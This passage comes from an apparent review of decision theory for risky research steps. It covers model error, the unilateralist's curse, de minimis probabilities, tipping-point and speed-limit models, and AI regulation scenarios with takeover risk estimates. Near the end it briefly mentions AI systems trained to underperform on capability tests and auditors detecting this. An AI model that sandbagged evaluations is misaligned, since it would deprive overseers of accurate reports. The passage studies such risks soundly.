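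Expected shortfall also works better when someone splits a project. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, objected that value at risk can make a combined portfolio look riskier than the sum of its parts. If a disaster costs 100, each of the two 4 percent steps has a value at risk of zero at the 5 percent level, because the chance of losing anything is below 5 percent. Together they have a value at risk of 100. The expected shortfall in the worst 5 percent of cases is 80 for each step and about 103 for the pair. A board that adds up the figures for the separate steps gets an expected shortfall of 160, which is too high but errs on the side of caution, and a value at risk of zero.

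Averaging step size over the worst cases requires someone to estimate how large the steps would be in the rarest of them, where there is the least evidence. The average's usefulness also depends on how harm changes with step size. If crossing a danger point does the same harm however far the step goes past it, the average will rank some projects wrongly. Averaging the harm instead avoids that mistake. In this situation, a cut-off on the chance of crossing the danger point also leaves out nothing relevant.

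### When the estimate itself is wrong

So far the board has known *p*. In practice somebody has to calculate it, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe *X* on the condition that its argument *A* is sound. The chance that a decision-maker needs is

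P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument behind it looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. The reported figure therefore hardly affects the total risk, which would still be about one in a million if that figure were one in a trillion.

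If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide mistakes into three kinds: the background theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a slip. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Longer arguments have more places for errors. One analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a collider creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the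 chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 percent.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support a number that small as an overall probability, even if every step happens to be correct.

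Model error can also matter for a cut-off as high as 1 percent if the field is new and the safety argument is weak. Suppose an assessor calculates a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is about 1.5 percent, so the project should fail even though the assessor's figure is below the cut-off.

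The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw mostly returns us to whatever we would have believed without the argument, rather than giving us evidence of danger, and for many experiments that would be a very low probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider, so they work backwards. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought that figure needed a separate argument to support it.

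Extra uncertainty could lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, they reply, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper, concluding that even someone 90 percent sure it is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

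A second argument for safety greatly reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory or data don't offer this protection. The paper also recommends having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up a "red" team to argue for danger against a "blue" team that attempts an objective assessment.

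A model can get the shape of the tail wrong. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that doubt about a model should make people more cautious wherever ruin is possible, and that such doubt matters far more with heavy tails. In a thin-tailed field, it might raise the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is still negligible. But an assessor can rely on this only if they are nearly certain that the tail is thin. Under the exponential distribution used earlier, the chance of a step above 20 is about 1 in 485 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the true distribution is the Pareto, the chance of such a step rises to about 1 in 160,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the assessor chose the wrong distribution.

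### Several teams able to take the same step

A cut-off that is strict enough for one laboratory may be too lax for five. Suppose a step is too dangerous to take, and each of five teams independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even when every team is unbiased and wants only the common good, because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. It is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

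In 1859, many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few of them "could do little harm", and his judgment alone was enough to release what became the country's most reviled pest.

In the paper's model, each team's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single team goes ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. With four teams, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

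Teams can counteract this, even without communicating, by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, a lone team should act on any estimate above 0. With two teams, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The threshold rises because each team, like a careful bidder in an auction, should judge the project's worth as if every other team had decided against it. Likewise, to keep the chance that any of the five teams wrongly clears the step at 10 percent, each team's own chance of doing so must be about 2 percent.

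Teams that can communicate have better options. They can pool their evidence, though sharing it may be dangerous and people often still disagree afterwards. They can also let an institution or a majority vote decide. In the model, majority voting gets close to the best possible result. Whether it would do as well with real laboratories depends on how independent their mistakes are. If all five laboratories rely on the same faulty safety report, the chance of a wrong decision is nearer 10 percent than 41 percent, but they will not discover the fault by voting.

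This reasoning also applies to vetoes. If any one of five boards can block a project, the most pessimistic board decides, and worthwhile research stops too often. A rule that keeps adding approvals replaces a bias toward proceeding with a bias toward stopping.

Critics doubt that unilateral action has done much harm overall. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn experiment and leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from this concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the narrower point that people wrongly assume the curse affects all agents, including rational ones. Neither criticism changes the arithmetic. The historical criticism is strongest for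 mistakes that people could later undo, and a research step past a danger point may not be reversible.

### Chances small enough to ignore

As the loss in the break-even formula grows, the acceptable chance shrinks towards zero. With a benefit of 3 and a loss of a trillion, it is three in a trillion. Anyone could then block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* acknowledges the objection but considers it irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The probabilities in dispute for particle colliders, however, are tiny.

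One response is to treat chances below some level as zero. Lawyers and regulators call such a level *de minimis*. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because healthy people of that age ignore it. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that rational people may discount very small probabilities to zero, and that this explains why they should refuse the mugger.

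Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reply that any such level leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including the certain death of a person. Suppose an experiment will kill exactly one person, chosen at random from a city of a million, so each resident has a one in a million chance of dying. A board that considers each resident separately and ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000 will ignore every resident's risk. The board could avoid this by combining the chances before comparing them with the level. But Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary people, with limited information and time, can't apply the principle in that form. Their objection resembles the problem with dividing projects, since both depend on how someone divides the risk.

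*Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) argues that people who ignore small chances can also be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose a director ignores chances below Buffon's level, and a coin toss will decide whether a project goes ahead. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1.5 in 10,000. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.75 in 10,000, so the director ignores it and pays a small fee to enter the project. If the coin comes up heads, the chance rises to 1.5 in 10,000, and the director pays another fee to withdraw. The director has then paid twice and has no project. Someone who foresaw the withdrawal could decline to enter. Kosonen considers several such escapes but concludes that the problem still counts against ignoring small chances.

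Monton's critics have the stronger argument about a general rule, because a defensible de minimis level would have to apply to combined risks, and nobody can list all the risks to combine. People still need a way to stop investigating far-fetched dangers, and the pencil example suggests one that does not depend on a fixed number. They can set a danger aside when nobody has described a mechanism by which the project would make it more likely. Model error also limits what a de minimis level could do, because an assessor who relies on one argument can rarely show that a risk is below one in a million. A much lower level would therefore seldom excuse a project for which someone has described a plausible mechanism.

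### Losses with no known limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which the expected-value calculation breaks down. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to secure one extra unit for certain in the distant future. Under his assumptions, the answer can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

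Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm, so that a catastrophe is a very negative *Y*. With the standard utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption. The amount worth giving up today is then

β × E[e^(−η*Y*)]

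where β is a discount factor and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If *Y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, this average is finite, because the chance of a catastrophe falls faster than its importance grows.

In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed distribution called Student's *t*. Its tail falls only as a power of *Y*, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so the average of that value is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays heavy with any finite amount. Extreme events are rare, so the data contain very little information about them.

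Weitzman had to put a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which restates the theorem, labels the floor *D*, for "death". The result depends heavily on where the floor is. Lowering it from 1 percent of today's consumption to 0.01 percent doubles how far *Y* can fall. If the tail probability falls with the tenth power of that distance, consumption is about 1,000 times less likely to reach the new floor than the old one. But with η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the new floor as at the old one, so the rarer catastrophe contributes about ten times as much to the average.

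Weitzman used climate change as his example. Starting from 22 published studies and allowing for feedbacks such as gases from thawing soils, he assumed a 5 percent chance that the Earth would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and argued that the crudeness was itself a reason for concern, because the expected loss grows as we know less about the tail.

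The economist William Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. One such condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid even a minute chance of total ruin. People do not behave that way about their own lives, and the infinity disappears if the utility function levels off at the bottom. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars.

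The literal infinity matters little for research decisions, because real harm has a ceiling. But the dependence on the floor matters, as the dependence on that ceiling did when harm grew with the cube of step size. A board in that position can't solve this problem by replacing a probability cut-off with expected harm, because its estimate of expected harm will depend mostly on what it assumes about the worst case.

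### Restating AI developers' cut-offs as expected harm

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe capabilities which would oblige them to take extra precautions. Few of these descriptions include a probability, and they differ between companies. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put them on a common scale. For the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, they propose to measure expected harm:

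expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add this up across kinds of attack, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. The same model does less expected harm if only a few trusted customers can use it, which a cut-off on capability alone doesn't account for.

They completed the calculation only for cyberattacks. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, they estimate that unrestricted paid access would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a California law that applies to single incidents. To keep the added harm below that level, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

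About 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from common, low-value crimes such as phishing, and relatively little from rare disasters. Total expected harm can therefore be high even when tail risk is low. A board worried about jumps would need to look at expected harm and tail risk separately.

The recommended cyber limit takes effect when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar figure. It is still a cut-off on capability, which matters because of the expected harm.

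For AI that speeds up AI research, they found that calculating harm was not feasible, so they used the size of the advance instead. Their limit is progress at least five times as fast as a fixed past trend for at least three months, which would put AI about a year ahead of that trend. By their calculation, Claude Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend. The rule measures a step after it has happened, so it could restrict the next step but not the one that crossed the limit.

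They produced no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they kill.

The cyber estimate draws on more data but is not much more certain. It starts from worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure rises or falls in proportion to that total. Anterola and colleagues used their own starting judgments, which they call "author-calibrated priors", for the division of losses among kinds of attack, the chances of success and the effect of restricting access. They advise against using these values to decide on a model's release until someone has checked them independently.

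## Theory of repeated steps towards a danger point nobody can locate

Sponsors may divide a project to get it past a probability cut-off, but laboratories also divide projects in good faith, because small steps seem safer than large ones. Small steps are safer only if something useful happens between them.

### Dividing one advance into two

Suppose a danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a laboratory has reached level 20 safely. The danger point must be in the remaining 80 units, so one step of 10 has a 10/80 chance of passing it, or 12.5 percent. With two steps of 5, the laboratory's chance of taking both safely is 75/80 × 70/75 = 70/80, so the risk is again 12.5 percent. A hundred steps of 0.1 would carry the same risk, because they also end at level 30.

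Now suppose that anyone who stops within 5 units of the danger point sees a warning, and that the laboratory saw none at 20. The danger point must then lie between 25 and 100. A single step of 10 passes it if it lies between 25 and 30, which has a chance of 5/75, or 6.7 percent. Two steps of 5 carry no risk. The laboratory already knows that 25 is safe, and there is a 6.7 percent chance that it sees a warning there and has to stop. If it sees none, the danger point must lie beyond 30, and the second step is safe too.

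This works only if each step is as large as planned. Suppose the first step, planned as 5, has a 10 percent chance of turning out to be 15. It would then end at 35, and the chance that the danger point lies between 25 and 35 is 10/75. Multiplying the two chances shows that a step that seemed to have no risk has a risk of 1.3 percent. If the second step is just as uncertain, the total risk is about 2.5 percent.

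Before the warning, the harm curve was straight, so only the average step size mattered. The warning makes the curve convex. A step from 20 now carries no risk up to a size of 5, and the risk rises from there, so uncertainty about size adds danger. For example, a step of exactly 5 is safe, but a step with a 90 percent chance of being 4 and a 10 percent chance of being 14 carries a 1.2 percent risk, even though its average size is also 5.

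Even without a warning, the option to stop can help if someone notices a crossing immediately and harm grows with distance past the danger point. A step of 10 that passes the danger point overshoots it by 5 on average, while a step of 1 overshoots it by 0.5. Time between steps also helps if people use it to build protection, such as a vaccine or better containment.

An unexpectedly large step weakens all of these advantages. The laboratory skips the points where it would have looked for a warning, can't stop until the step is over, and reaches the new level before anyone has built the protection needed there.

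### How much a safe record reassures

Each safe step rules out some locations for the danger point. Whether that makes the next step more or less dangerous depends on what people believed at the start. The table compares three beliefs under which a step of 10 from level 20 has the same risk.

| Belief about the danger point | Risk of a step of 10 from level 20 | Risk of a step of 10 from level 80 |
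|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere up to 100 | 12.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Same hazard per unit at every level | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Chance of lying beyond level *x* is 50/(50 + *x*) | 12.5 percent | 7.1 percent |

If the danger point must lie below 100, every safe step narrows the range where it could be and makes the next step riskier. Under the belief in the bottom row, a long safe record mostly suggests that the danger point is very far away. A safe record is only weak evidence about which belief is right. The chance of getting safely from 20 to 80 is 25 percent under the top row and 54 percent under the bottom row, so a laboratory that does it has evidence of only about two to one for the more comforting belief.

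### Deciding where to stop

Resource economists worked on this problem before anyone applied it to research. Tsur and Zemel (1995), in *Uncertainty and irreversibility in groundwater resource management*, studied how much water a manager should pump from an aquifer when pumping too much would cause irreversible damage. For example, salt water may enter and make the aquifer unusable once the water table falls below a certain level. If the manager knows that level, the best policy always leads to the same final water table. If the manager doesn't know it, there are ranges of water table levels at which the best policy is to pump only as much as nature replaces. Pumping more would be worthwhile if the manager knew where the danger was, but without that knowledge the expected loss is too high.

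A simplified version shows where such a range comes from. Suppose each unit of advance is worth 1, a disaster is a loss of 50, and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere up to 100. At a level *x* that has proved safe, the chance of disaster from a small further advance is 1/(100 − *x*) per unit. The expected loss per unit is therefore 50/(100 − *x*), which is less than the gain of 1 only below level 50. A laboratory that starts at 20 should stop at 50. A laboratory already at 60 should stay there, because it knows that every level up to 60 is safe and would gain nothing by going back. If both knew that the danger point was at 90, both should go almost that far.

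The laboratory can write this plan down before it starts, because all it learns along the way is that no disaster has happened yet, and each step of the plan already assumes that. Pausing after every unit to reconsider would therefore change nothing. The option to stop has value only if a pause could reveal more than the absence of a disaster so far.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, applied similar reasoning to global warming. They added a danger point to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit, which they usually set at 4.27°C of warming since 1900. As warming rises from *T*₁ to *T*₂, the chance of passing the danger point is

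(*T*₂ − *T*₁) / (4.27 − *T*₁)

This rule gave 10/80 in the worked example. Another tenth of a degree carries a risk of about 3 percent when warming has reached 1°C and about 8 percent when it has reached 3°C.

In this model, passing the danger point either makes temperatures more sensitive to carbon dioxide or slows its removal from the air. The best policy lets warming peak at 3.3°C if there is no danger point, but at 2.8°C under the strongest increase in sensitivity. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, likewise report that possible tipping points lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

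Under the model's assumptions, that reduction lowers the chance of passing the danger point on the way to the peak only from about 73 percent to about 58 percent. The policymaker accepts this risk because sharp emission cuts afterwards can still limit the damage, and they work better if there is less carbon dioxide in the air when the point is passed. A policymaker facing a disaster with no recovery would have to be stricter.

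The prospect of rescue can also make people less careful. Lemoine and Traeger describe a heavily indebted country that has less reason to avoid a crisis because it expects its creditors to write off part of the debt if one occurs.

The location of a danger point is a clear case of an unknown probability, and aversion to this ambiguity can make a policymaker either more or less willing to pay for prevention. When the hazard is small, an ambiguity-averse policymaker gives the bad outcome extra weight and will pay more to make it less likely. When the hazard is large and expensive to reduce, the same policymaker may prefer to save resources for coping with the disaster. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, found that ambiguity aversion raised the best carbon tax only slightly in the climate model, where the yearly hazard is small.

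### When harm comes late or nobody notices the crossing

In the models discussed so far, surviving a step proves that it was safe. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020), passing the danger point triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, so survival is weaker evidence of safety. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may already be on course for catastrophic melting without anyone knowing.

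Suppose the average delay is ten years, and a laboratory has just taken the step from 20 to 30, with its 12.5 percent risk. After one quiet year, the chance that it has triggered a catastrophe is still 11.4 percent. After five quiet years it is 8.0 percent, and after twenty it is 1.9 percent. If the laboratory had moved to 25 ten years ago and to 30 last year, the chance today would be 8.3 percent instead of 11.4, because it would have had more time to see the results of the first step.

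Liski and Salanié call the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way the "legacy of the past". In one of their main cases, the decision-maker should stop advancing when

gain from one more unit = α/(α + δ) × [π × *D*′ + (1 − π) × ρ × *D*]

Here π is the legacy of the past and *D* is the damage from a catastrophe. *D*′ is the extra damage from being one unit further along when it arrives, and ρ is the chance of hitting the danger point per unit of new ground. The fraction in front gives less weight to later harm, where α is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives and δ is the discount rate.

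If the damage doesn't depend on how far the laboratory has gone, *D*′ is zero, and a larger legacy makes the right-hand side smaller. Suppose a laboratory should stop at 50 because a disaster would do 50 units of damage. If it thought there was a 20 percent chance that it had already triggered the disaster, then under the formula it should stop at 60 instead, ignoring discounting. The catastrophe may be coming anyway, so it is better to collect more of the benefits first. Liski and Salanié describe such a decision-maker as fatalistic.

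When the damage depends heavily on the level, the best response to a large legacy is to retreat, wait for some quiet years and then advance again. A skater who hears the ice crack can turn back while it still holds, and will come to less harm near the shore if it breaks. In a pandemic, the same reasoning can justify a strict lockdown followed by a gradual reopening. Researchers can retreat from only some of their steps, since a laboratory can destroy a virus sample but can't take back a method it has published.

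Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, rule out retreat. They build on a line of models, including Tsur and Zemel's from 1996, in which passing the danger point raises the rate of catastrophes instead of causing one immediately. Earlier authors mostly assumed that the decision-maker would notice the crossing. Guillouet and Martimort assume that nobody does, so a quiet period is the only evidence that the point hasn't been passed, and it can be very weak evidence. If passing the point adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, ten quiet years lower the chance that it has been passed from 12.5 percent to 11.4 percent.

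In one numerical example, the decision-maker starts out believing there is a 90 percent chance that the danger point has already been passed and a 10 percent chance that it lies 10 units ahead. Someone with no concern for the future would advance 2 units per period. Someone certain that the danger point lay ahead would start at 0.59 units per period and slow down on the way. The doubtful decision-maker starts at 1.85, because it is probably too late for caution to help. If the danger point had been passed, disaster would follow after one period on average, so five periods without disaster cut the 90 percent to about 6 percent. By then the doubtful decision-maker has learned that the danger point probably still lies ahead, and has slowed to below the pace of the person who was certain. Because of the fast start, the doubtful decision-maker still covers the 10 units in about 18 periods, compared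 with 25 for the person who was certain.

Similarly, a researcher who believes that a dangerous method is already in the wrong hands has reason to publish freely, but also has reason to become more careful if years pass without misuse.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

The decision-makers in these models suffer all the harm their mistakes cause. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead looked for the best rule when a firm controls the technology, knows more about its dangers than the regulator does and may care less about them. People can learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, or by waiting.

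A small example shows why a regulator might want to limit speed. Suppose a technology at full scale has an 80 percent chance of benefiting society by 1 a year and a 20 percent chance of harming it by 3 a year, and everyone will know which in a year. Over two years, scaling up now is worth 2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.4 on average. Waiting a year and going ahead only if the technology turns out to be beneficial is worth 0.8. But a firm that bears only half of the harm expects 2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5) = 1.0 from going ahead now, so it won't wait unless someone forces it to.

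Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's *adaptive speed limit*, the regulator works out how it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information. That path caps the firm's level in each period, and the regulator updates the cap as it learns more. The firm can scale up more slowly, and it pays no tax as long as it stays within the cap.

They proved that society then does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. This holds for any extra information the firm might have and any preferences their model allows. No tax or other rule in the model offers a better guarantee. The proof depends on the firm being at least as keen to advance as society is. If such a firm goes more slowly than it has to, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something useful, and in either case holding back also benefits society. A second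 theorem shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace partway through.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The technology is either good or bad, and the firm and the regulator start with the same probability that it is bad. The firm knows everything the regulator knows. The regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap. Even then, the guarantee is limited by the regulator's information. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and a firm with the same mistaken belief will develop the technology up to that cap.

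A more basic difficulty is that the model doesn't allow for jumps. Its firm learns as it scales up and can stop at any level. A laboratory that aims below the cap may land above it by accident, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. To be sure of staying within a cap of 30, a laboratory at 20 would have to forgo a step it expects to be 5 but that might turn out to be 15.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also considered the possibility that people could use time to make the technology safer. Their results still hold if a bad technology can become a good one while people work on it, provided that this is no easier at larger scales.

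### Protection built between steps

How much safety the extra time can buy is the main question in Gan's model of AI regulation. An AI laboratory divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research, safety research and customers. At any moment,

hazard = [*h* + *k* × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Both hazards can depend on the level of capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard from then on.

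Suppose the laboratory pauses for a short time and then continues along the same path as before. The hazard saved per month of pause is

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still for that month. In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. Near the end, the current system is itself dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, and after month 15.9 a pause adds more hazard than it saves.

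If safety research achieves nothing (*m* = 0), slowing down can make things worse, because the laboratory spends longer exposed to each dangerous system. In the scenario, reserving most compute for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making the laboratory use older AI systems for its capability research would raise it by 16.8 points.

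AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early, because the risks are higher then and smarter AI could help with safety research. Gan's calculations support this only under particular conditions. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the beginning. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes useless as AI advances, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

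The model's hazard cap comes from AI Futures Project's illustration of 1 percent a month. AI Futures Project started from a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and supposed that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the remaining risk averages roughly 1 percent each per month, though the cap would have to be higher because the early months are safer than the later ones.

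Gan caps the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of the three companies, or 0.0492 combined. Gan also adds a deadline so that a rival can't overtake. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in all. Safety knowledge must cut the final system's state hazard by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

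Under one policy that can keep to both, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so the same capability research takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, a level that Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. At that bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services and receive nothing for the first 30 months.

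The 75 percent figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so it isn't quite comparable with the 8 percent figure. At that productivity, the policy's risk is 2 percent. The cap alone would reduce the risk far less, because a hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

All of these percentages rest on judgments. AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example", and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates" and cites surveys of AI researchers with lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk wouldn't change how productive safety research must be for the policy to work, because Gan's method would lower the cap in proportion. Nobody has measured how much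 a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so nobody knows whether a real laboratory could meet such a cap in time.

### Whether a jump is worse than the same distance walked

Gan counts step hazard per unit of advance, so before counting any protection, a jump of 10 units is no worse in that model than ten steps of 1. The same was true of the worked example without warnings, but not of the version with warnings. The table compares Gan's assumption with two alternatives.

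| Hazard of a step | Risk of one step of 10 | Risk of ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per unit | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 0.001 times the square of its size | 9.5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 0.01, whatever its size | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent |

A hazard that grows with the square of the step's size is plausible when safety depends on experience with the previous level. Tests and safeguards designed for one system may work well on a slightly stronger one but fail on a much stronger one. A fixed hazard per step is plausible when the attempt itself is dangerous. If every experiment with a live virus could infect staff, ten cautious experiments could be riskier than one bold one. Most research probably involves both kinds of hazard, but none of the models here includes data that could show the proportions.

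Even when step hazard is proportional to distance, walking has one advantage over jumping in Gan's model, because protection can grow on the way. At the scenario's usual rate, safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month. With a hazard of 0.01 per unit, ten steps of 1 taken a month apart would carry a risk of just under 7 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for a single jump of 10. State hazard during those ten months would offset some or all of the difference.

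One of Gan's results depends heavily on this assumption. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory afterwards moves through the more dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to each. If step hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, as Gan acknowledges it might, the faster progress could add more risk than it removed.

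Gan's policies also depend on the laboratory being able to control its pace. As the hazard approaches the cap, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay under it. A training run that produces a much stronger system than expected would leave no time to slow down.

### Testing whenever compute has grown by a set amount

A laboratory that wants to benefit from warnings has to decide how often to stop and look for them. In their safety policies, AI developers have required new tests whenever the compute used in training grows by a set multiple. This rule divides development into steps, and it works well if each such increase in compute produces a roughly equal advance.

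In Gan's scenario, tests scheduled by compute growth would miss the dangerous period. A laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so a rule that required a test after every fourfold increase would schedule tests at months 12 and 24. At full speed, the laboratory covers only about 29 percent of the capability range by month 12 and the other 71 percent by month 18. The hazard first exceeds the cap in month 13, so the first test would come just before the dangerous period and the second after it. Testing after every doubling would add tests at months 6 and 18, but the period is over by month 18.

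Counting better algorithms as extra compute would put more tests in the later months, when AI is speeding up its own development. But someone would first have to measure how much the algorithms had improved, and a sudden improvement could produce a jump.

The alternative is to measure capability itself. AI Futures Project recommends that governments learn to do this, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Regulators could then adjust the limits on compute as capabilities change. Companies might train their systems to do badly on the tests, but AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the systems extra training on the tested tasks.

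In the worked example, stopping every 5 units was enough because the warning appeared up to 5 units before the danger point. To choose a safe interval, a developer needs to know how far ahead its tests can detect danger and the most, not just the average, that capability could rise before the next test.

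## Laboratory experiments on people facing an unknown danger point

The decision-makers in the previous section's models work out where they should stop and then stop there. Experimenters have put people in similar situations, with small sums of money at stake, to see where they stop. Some experiments test one person's judgment. In others, several people share a danger point, and a group can go too far even when every member understands the risk.

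### Searching near a forbidden region

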